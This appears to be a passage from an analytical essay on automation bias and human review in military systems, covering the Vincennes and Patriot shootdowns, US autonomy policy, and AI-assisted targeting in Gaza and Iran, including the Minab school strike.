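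The researchers planned to ask the officers playing the captain and tactical action officer to rank the threats during each scenario. The rankings could show that these two officers had a wrong picture, but not where it began. To find that out, the researchers could give the identification supervisor one ambiguous IFF reply, then privately ask all six officers at the same moment what the aircraft was and how sure they were. If the supervisor said he was 60 percent sure and the captain said 95 percent, the extra certainty would have come from within the team.

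## Training and doctrine after the incidents, and whether they worked

Judging a reform by later events requires knowing that it reached the crews and that they then faced a comparable danger. Both are hard to establish for the Navy after 1988 and for the Army after 2003. Eleven years after the Vincennes shootdown, for example, TADMUS researchers were still testing their new display in a simulator.

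### The Navy after 1988

Fogarty proposed an IFF readout that follows the selected aircraft, and Crowe proposed an "ascending" or "descending" label. Each proposal addressed a specific fault, but it is harder to establish when ships received either change. Displays in general seem to have improved slowly, since Morrison and colleagues were still criticizing the Navy's existing systems in 1996.

Training on identification may have changed less than it needed to after the accident. Kahn and colleagues treat the 1991 Navy manual's warning about faulty IFF equipment as a sign that the Navy taught crews to doubt the machine. But in the same manual, the Navy advised hurried crews to treat an aircraft that had not answered correctly as an enemy, which was close to the assumption the Vincennes crew had started with. The Navy also urged sailors to train until their actions became "almost second nature,"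 which sounds a lot like the drills that an Army board later criticized in Patriot crews.

The Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets in 2024, which shows that an Aegis crew expecting an attack could still misidentify aircraft. This does not mean the reforms failed, because the ship's IFF system had stopped working, which is a different fault from a readout pointed at the wrong place.

### The Army after 2003

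The Army's first reform was a rule that kept launchers in standby. It failed within ten days, when Patriot missiles shot down the F/A-18.

The next change, after the second shootdown, was much cruder. Hawley writes that the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in his view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them.

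Raising the firing threshold ended the shootdowns without making anyone better at telling an aircraft from a missile. The Air Force had raised it so far that a crew could hardly shoot down an aircraft by mistake, but could easily have failed to fire at a real missile.

Hawley's 2017 account separates what the Army had carried through from what it had not:

| Area | Changed by 2017 | Not changed by 2017 |
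|---|---|---|
| Authority to fire | The Air Force kept control of every Patriot shot | – |
| Checks on a decision | More oversight along the chain of command | – |
| Training content | Cases like those of 2003; how to query the computer's classification and identification of a track | Mostly additions to older courses |
| Training length and method | – | No substantial increase in length; recommended new methods not adopted |
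| Time in the job | – | Soldiers still moved on before becoming proficient |
| Software | Upgrades | Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests |

He thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted that the system is not always right. His most worrying point is that the old errors persisted in tests, particularly since they happened mostly when events went "off-script" and crews met something they had not trained for. The new cases in the training course may only have taught crews to recognize the accidents of 2003. If crews had learned to question tracks in general, they should have coped better with unfamiliar ones.

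Hawley gives no error rates for these tests, so it is unclear from his account whether mistakes had become rarer. He had also been recommending longer and different training for years, so he had reason to notice that it was missing.

### Two philosophies

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two weapons have much the same manual and automatic modes, but the Army and Navy used them differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy preferred human decisions and assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis could do it alone.

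Aegis also lets a commander set the limits of automation more finely than Patriot does. It has separate rules for sending IFF queries within a chosen area, labeling tracks and deleting false ones. A crew can switch on any of these without the others, so the captain can decide in calm conditions which jobs to give the computer. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none," with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it is under way.

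Setting limits in advance gives people time to think, but it moves the risk to the choice of settings. A rule that labels any fast aircraft from a certain coast as hostile will mislabel every airliner that fits that description, however carefully the captain considered the rule.

### Whether the difference explains the record

The Navy's record does not suggest that its approach is safer. Patriot batteries wrongly shot down two aircraft in 2003, and Aegis cruisers also wrongly shot down two, one in 1988 and one in 2024. A month before the Gettysburg's 2024 shootdown, Kahn and colleagues published their conclusion that either approach can end in disaster.

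Two accidents per system are also too few to compare their accident rates. When an event happens twice in a period, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number in a similar period runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. One system could be many times more dangerous than the other and still have had the same number of accidents.

The crews' exposure differed just as much. Patriot crews in 2003 worked beneath heavy coalition air traffic. Aegis cruisers spend most of their time at sea away from combat, and the airliner that one of them encountered in 1988 was a kind of target that no Patriot crew faced in 2003. An accident rate per year of service would therefore make Aegis look safer than it is, and a rate per engagement would depend on how many missiles the enemy fired.

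Patriot crews used automatic mode in both the 1991 and 2003 wars with Iraq, but the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft happened in 2003. Hawley knew of anecdotal "close calls" with friendly aircraft in 1991 but no shootdowns. Luck could explain the difference. So could the larger number of real missiles in 1991, which would have made a missile symbol more likely to be correct.

The services do not apply their philosophies consistently. Many Navy ships carry Phalanx, which in automatic mode fires without human approval because a missile skimming the waves leaves no time to get it. How much a service lets a machine do depends at least partly on the speed of the threat. Investigators also criticized the Gettysburg's crew for relying too much on technology, which would be unexpected in a service biased toward human judgment.

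The philosophy probably does affect which mistakes are likely. Patriot's defaults made it easy for a wrong symbol to lead to a launch, while the Vincennes's many human reporters made it easy for a wrong remark to be accepted as fact. The record supports only a conclusion about which kind of accident to guard against.

### What policy now asks

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Its guidelines are meant to make failures less likely and less harmful.

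In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text apparently remains the latest public version. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment.

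Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further, arguing that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" already removed the requirement for human judgment. The group campaigns against autonomous weapons, and its wording is cautious. A Congressional Research Service primer (2026) published the same month still presented the directive as US policy.

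The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American wording alongside similar phrases from Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). None of the three phrases specifies how long an officer must have to examine a target, or what share of the machine's mistakes a crew should be able to catch.

In Hawley's experience, similar wording had little effect on the design or operation of automated air defenses like Patriot. For roughly 20 years, he writes, these systems had to operate under "positive human control," which nobody clearly defined. Officials could say that a system met the requirement if there was "a warm body" at the console, as there was when a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado.

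In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias." More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It also relies on training, which only partly reduced errors among Skitka's students and would not have shown the Patriot crew the wider air picture before they fired on the Tornado.

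A United Nations group of government experts has spent years drafting rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 reported, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, that phrases on human control and protection had disappeared from the draft. In November a conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the 128 countries involved agreed to keep talking until 2028. Stanciuc, in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), blames both Russia and the United States. The talks have produced no binding rule on how to guard against automation bias.

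### Software that recommends but does not fire

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, a category that does not include decision support systems, which rank, recommend or summarize for a person who formally decides. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a gap. They argue that policymakers have wrongly assumed that such software preserves human judgment because a person still authorizes the strike, even though the software has shaped the choice before that person sees it.

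The Tornado shootdown supports them. If the Army had run Patriot's classification program on a laptop with no connection to a launcher, and an officer had read the symbol and ordered another unit to fire, the mistake would have been identical, but the directive would not have covered the laptop.

One reasonable argument for the narrower scope is that militaries also use software for maps, weather and supply, and treating all of it as a weapon would bury the important reviews under trivial ones. Review could instead depend on the output's purpose, covering software that names people or places to attack but not software that forecasts rain. CSIS takes a related view and recommends that the Pentagon treat the software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

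Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a revised directive to name a person accountable for each engagement, require legal review of the software and preserve records of how it reached its recommendations. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting, which is the hardest part to carry out. If software generates 100 targets a day and each needs ten minutes of review at each of three stages, the reviews take 50 hours of work a day. Without enough staff, officers ordered to review carefully would still have to hurry.

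### Which measures have evidence behind them

Hawley wants training built on "tough cases" that stretch a crew's understanding, including cases where the machine is wrong. Experiments give this some support. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had not. Their checks were still often incomplete, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would keep checking as thoroughly after a year of correct advice.

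Direct evidence also supports telling people how reliable an aid is. In the experiment with 24 participants, their willingness to shoot at "unknown" figures varied with the reliability they had been told. Giving people this information is easy, although in air defense the stated reliability would have to change with the day's traffic.

Research with civilians gives some support for having operators make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice about the ingredients of meals, including having them decide first. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. People liked the most effective versions least, so a tired crew might look for ways around them. Deciding first also takes time, so it is impractical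 for a weapon that fires within six seconds but possible for a planned strike.

Longer experience has the weakest experimental support, though Hawley may well be right about it. Airline pilots still made serious mistakes in simulators, while air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators did better. The controllers and plant operators had rich information, so experience may help most when people have information they can check. Keeping soldiers in a Patriot van for five years may achieve little unless the army also gives them a better air picture.

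None of these measures has been tested with weapons crews over months of ordinary duty. The first three are easy to test, but longer postings would take years to compare.

### Why few later accidents prove little

Wrongful shootdowns are rare even when crews are badly prepared, so a quiet period is likely whether or not a reform works. Suppose Patriot units have 12,000 encounters a year with friendly aircraft. As in the earlier example, the computer mislabels one in 10,000 and crews miss one mistake in ten:

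expected shootdowns a year = 12,000 ÷ 10,000 × 0.1 = 0.12

The expected number over five years is then 0.6, and the chance of having none is about 55 percent. If new training halves the share of mistakes that crews miss, the expected number falls to 0.3 and the chance of five clean years rises to 74 percent. Someone who initially gave the training a 50 percent chance of working should raise that to only 57 percent after five clean years (0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.55)). Reaching 20-to-1 odds that the training worked would take about 50 clean years.

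The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes, but in practice services change several things at once. After 2003 the Army altered its training while the Air Force controlled every shot, so no one could tell from a clean record which measure was responsible.

Planting errors in exercises would give an answer much sooner. Testers could have the computer mislabel a friendly aircraft without warning and count how often crews catch it. They would need about 430 planted errors each for crews with the old training and crews with the new to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in missed errors from 10 percent to 5 percent. With ten errors per crew, that means 43 crews in each group, or somewhat more because a crew's responses are not independent of each other. The testers would also have to simulate missile attacks and count how many missiles the crews let through, because a crew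 that never fired would score perfectly on the first test. Ten planted errors would make a crew more suspicious than usual, so it would probably perform better in the exercise than in service.

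## Human review of AI target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

Officers planning an air strike judge buildings and people, sometimes days ahead, so they could check much more before anyone fires than Patriot crews, who have seconds to judge an object in flight. Many officers now use decision support systems to find and rank targets. Reports from Gaza and Iran suggest that some of their checking was nominal review, meaning human approval that is part of the procedure but has little chance of catching an error.

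Most of these reports rely on anonymous officials. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has released recordings, like the Vincennes tapes, that would show what a reviewer saw and for how long.

### From satellite image to approved strike

In Iran, American planners used the Maven Smart System, software made by the company Palantir. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had already used Maven's image recognition to find targets in Iraq in 2024. Airwars describes its statement about those strikes as the first of its kind by the US military. A fixed site such as a naval base passes through roughly five steps:

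1. Analysts study satellite images and other intelligence, then record in a database what the site is. The main American database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation.
2. Central Command keeps a list of possible targets, built up over decades, which military lawyers examine. They should remove any site that they know to be a school.
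3. Maven combines radar, imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. It also proposes which unit should strike a target and with what weapons, as a Pentagon official explained in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It can suggest and rank targets too, and Anthropic's language model Claude summarizes documents for it.
4. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images. Commanders can also order "target vetting," an optional check of the underlying intelligence.
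5. A commander approves the strike.

The second and fourth steps come mainly from *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article based partly on interviews with former military leaders. Both steps describe usual practice, which planners may not have followed for every target.

By the last step, someone has reduced years of images and reports to a label such as "naval facility." A commander who sees only the label can check that a naval facility is a lawful target, but can't check whether the building is still a naval facility.

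Image recognition can also add errors. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures matter most for finding vehicles and launchers and have little bearing on a building that an analyst labeled years earlier.

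### The claims about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on signs such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant or often changing phones. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

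According to the officers, the army approved wide use of these names after checking a sample of several hundred and finding about 90 percent of them correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

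The dispute is partly about wording, since software that scores people using several intelligence sources could fit either description. The army's statement about its rules doesn't contradict the officers, who were describing what they did in practice. Testimony from six people with direct experience is reasonable evidence of what happened in their own units, but not everywhere. The Guardian published the same testimony on the same day, but it had received the material from Abraham, so its article was not independent confirmation.

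Later reporting suggests that review in some units involved more than a 20-second look. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that before the war the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that it required only one after the war began. The newspaper also quoted a soldier who said that some troops skipped even that step.

### What a 20-second review can catch

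The reported numbers make it possible to estimate how much work a real check would have taken:

37,000 names × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

37,000 names × 20 minutes = 740,000 minutes, or about 12,300 hours

| Time per name | Total work | Time for 20 reviewers working ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 day |
| 2 minutes | 1,230 hours | 6 days |
| 20 minutes | 12,300 hours | 62 days |

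If 10 percent of the names were wrong, reviewers had 3,700 mistakes to catch. The 10 percent figure is an estimate from a sample, so the true number is uncertain. If the sample had 300 names, for example, the usual margin of error would put the total between about 2,400 and 5,000.

Confirming that a target is a man would catch very few of the wrong names. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defense workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. Many of these people would also be men. If one wrong name in 20 belonged to a woman, the check would remove only 185 of the 3,700 wrong names.

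A reviewer could compare a person's phone, address and relatives with other records in twenty minutes. If that caught half of the mistakes, reviewers would remove 1,850 wrong names in 12,300 hours, or one for every 6.7 hours of work. That is a lot of work for an intelligence unit at war, but very little time to spend preventing a wrongful killing. Abraham's sources said that the army often struck these people at home, so one wrong name could also lead to the deaths of a whole family.

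The army also would not have needed to review all 37,000 people at once, because that was the number Lavender had marked, not the number Israel had attacked. If 5,000 of them were about to become targets, 20 reviewers could have spent 20 minutes on each in a little over eight days.

A final check of 20 seconds can be enough if somebody has already examined the evidence carefully, so whether anyone did matters more than the length of the final check. The army says its analysts did, but Abraham's sources say they often did not.

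### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. By 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026).

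American records still listed the building as part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and entered a note in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, and planners used seven-year-old images, The Decoder reports.

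The information was not hard to find. Later satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti notes.

Senior commanders may also have bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, according to earlier CNN reporting described in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said they did so for "expediency," in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. These warnings were more general than the 2019 note, which commanders never received, but on this account commanders knew that much of their information was old.

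*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis by O'Connor (2026), reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. O'Connor writes that Maven, an AI system, helped with the first day's strikes. The Decoder makes the stronger claim that Maven "suggested" about 1,000 targets that day. O'Connor's wording seems safer, because planners could have chosen a site years earlier and used Maven only to assign a weapon to it.

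Planners didn't have to review targets at the pace of the strikes, a thousand in a day or one every 86 seconds, because most fixed sites would have been on the list long before the war. If a fresh check took an hour, 42 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in two 12-hour shifts each. Some sites would have needed longer, but searching for a building's name or comparing two satellite images does not take days. Central Command probably could have gained review time by adding staff, which the crew of a Phalanx cannot do.

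Finding those staff might have been difficult. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven program, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Central Command had also reportedly gone from more than ten specialists in risks to civilians to one full-time employee, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026). Bloomberg reported that none of these specialists assessed the school site before the strike.

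### Blaming the people, the process or the trust in Maven

Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had built the target list. They said the compound was a fixed target that people would have selected in advance, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might even have prevented the strike, since software can compare images and search public records faster than people can. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March also thought the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error in wartime.

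In the Lawfare article *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) blames how the Pentagon chooses targets. The Pentagon had created a program to reduce civilian harm, with about 166 staff, and then dismantled it. Crootof thinks that bad data probably led to the strike, and that whether AI was involved is not the main problem.

Bloomberg's later account, which EconoTimes summarizes, cites people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They said that Maven included the school site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. Maven had also cut the time needed to compile target lists from hours to minutes.

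The sources disagree most sharply over whether Maven recommended this site. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know than Albergotti, who published less than three weeks after the strike and relied partly on former officers describing normal procedure. But the people in the review may have had reasons to emphasize the software, and nobody outside the military can compare their account with the report itself.

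The accounts are compatible on most other points. Analysts left a wrong entry in the database, Maven drew on it, and Maven's users did not question the result. What looked like too much trust in Maven may therefore have been too much trust in the database.

The school would have been on Central Command's target list, with the same label, even if the list had been printed on paper. Maven could have made the mistake more likely only by changing how people treated the entry. A reviewer who knew that the software combined satellite, radar and communications data might have assumed that these sources confirmed the label, when Maven was only repeating it. The review could test this by comparing how often staff ordered extra vetting for sites that Maven recommended and for sites that planners chose without it.

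If the staff did trust Maven in this way, Minab is a better example of automation bias than the Tornado shootdown, because contrary evidence existed and the staff, unlike the Patriot crew, probably had time to look for it. CNN's sources describe a different problem. A commander who knows that the data are old and approves the strike anyway to save time is accepting a risk to civilians rather than being misled by a machine, and training about automation bias would not address that.

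A crew member on the Vincennes labeled the airliner an F-14. Crootof, who cites the incident as an example of automation bias, incorrectly writes that Aegis gave the airliner a fighter's icon. The Tornado is a closer precedent because the computer did misclassify that aircraft.

### Changes at Central Command and the unreleased inquiry

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

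A flag for new walls or a school's business listing would have addressed the Minab error directly. But commanders had reportedly passed over earlier warnings, so adding more may achieve little unless someone has to resolve each one before approving the strike. Suppose Maven flags 200 of 1,000 targets and ten of those 200 are civilian sites. The other 190 flags would be false alarms, and hurried officers might start to dismiss them all, as in the cry-wolf effect. They might also assume the 800 unflagged targets are safe to strike, although the software could have missed civilian sites among them.

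Maven still cannot correct the official database. If an analyst overrules a wrong label in Maven but nobody changes the database entry, the same mistake can reappear in any other system that uses that entry. The database's replacement is years behind schedule.

The Pentagon's inquiry could show which explanation is right, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that its findings were still unreleased. Central Command appointed an investigating officer from outside its chain of command in March, and the officer reportedly submitted findings in April. A US official told CNN that Central Command then needed to investigate further because the failures went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had not confirmed this, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report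 after reported delay* (2026).

Cohen's sources said that even within the military, only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although American commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. By early July, the military had not ordered the final stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence about a strike. One official said the inquiry replaced this stage, while another source said both could have happened at the same time.

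### A false report about a Chinese ship

Maven reportedly repeated a human mistake at Minab, but in another case from 2026, an AI system seems to have introduced the mistake. American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese vessel because an intelligence report indicated it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN report of 18 September. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

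The published account omits how officials found the error, what the ship was carrying and how close the forces came to boarding it. Someone may have checked the shipping documents, asked the analyst for the original source or doubted the claim. The difference matters because a routine check would probably catch the next mistake too, while a skeptical officer might not be on duty when it happens.

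The case shows that people can stop an AI error before anyone acts on it. Boarding a Chinese ship is rare and could start a crisis, so senior officials had a strong reason to double-check the report. One building on a list of 1,000 is less likely to get the same scrutiny. The case also does not show how often review catches such errors, because nobody knows how many other false reports went unnoticed.

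The chatbot's answer had also gone into an intelligence report, much as a supervisor's "possible F-14" became "F-14" on the Vincennes. An officer who reads that a ship carries nuclear components may not know whether the claim came from an inspector, an intercepted message or a chatbot. Marking the origin of each claim would at least help the officer decide which ones to check first.

### What the reviewer does not see

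On the Vincennes, someone who doubted the reported descent could have read the correct altitude from a console. A commander reviewing the Minab target would have had to look outside the target file for evidence of the school. Examining the file more carefully might not have helped, because everything in it could have been consistent with the wrong label.

Reviewers commonly miss errors made before a recommendation reaches them. In Gaza, someone had to decide which behavior counted as a sign of militancy and how high a score made a person a target. Lowering that threshold would add thousands of names at once, many of them doubtful. An officer who reviewed one name at a time might never learn that it had changed.

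Reviewers can remove a wrong target from a list, but they cannot easily tell when the software has ranked a better one too low to appear. A screen that offers a choice of aircraft and missiles may also leave out the option of waiting a day for new images. Mary Cummings's missile experiments raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

Reviewers may also never find out that they were wrong. The Vincennes crew's superiors knew within hours that an airliner was missing, but after an air strike on a house, the attacker may never establish who was inside. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without those checks, an officer who has approved 500 recommendations cannot know whether five or 50 of them were mistakes, and so cannot develop calibrated trust.

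### Whether people do better without the software

People have made similar mistakes with little or no help from AI. In 2015, American forces struck a medical facility in Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. In 2021, another mistaken American strike in the country killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof attributes both strikes to confirmation bias, which led operators to read ambiguous signs as evidence of a legitimate target. Crootof also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

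These cases are a good reason not to treat human-only targeting as a safe alternative. They do not show that AI is safer, because half of the harmful incidents may not come from half of the strikes. A fair comparison would need the rate of wrong-target strikes with and without the software, for similar kinds of targets. No such figures are public for Maven or Lavender.

Albergotti compares AI targeting with self-driving cars, which can have terrible accidents and still be safer overall. The comparison doesn't account for the number of strikes, although Albergotti separately warns that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. A self-driving car usually makes a trip that someone would have made anyway, but targeting software can make many more strikes possible. If officers strike 100 targets without the software and get 4 percent wrong, they make four mistakes. If the software cuts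 the error rate to 1 percent but lets them strike 1,000 targets, they make ten.

The war in Iran offers little support for the argument that the extra strikes might shorten a war and save lives. Central Command had reportedly run through most of its target list by July, but the fighting was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

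An Israeli experiment found officers more reluctant to approve a strike based on AI than one based on human intelligence. This challenges the claims about rubber-stamping, because it makes it harder to believe that officers defer to any machine by nature. But the participants knew which information came from AI. At Minab, human analysts supplied the target's label, which then passed through Maven, so even an officer who distrusted AI might have accepted it as ordinary intelligence.

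The experiment also did not reproduce the first day of a war, when commanders wanted 1,000 targets. An officer can distrust a recommendation and still approve it because hundreds more need review, superiors want the list finished, and the officer would have to justify a refusal. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but that person may not have had the evidence, time or authority to reject the target.
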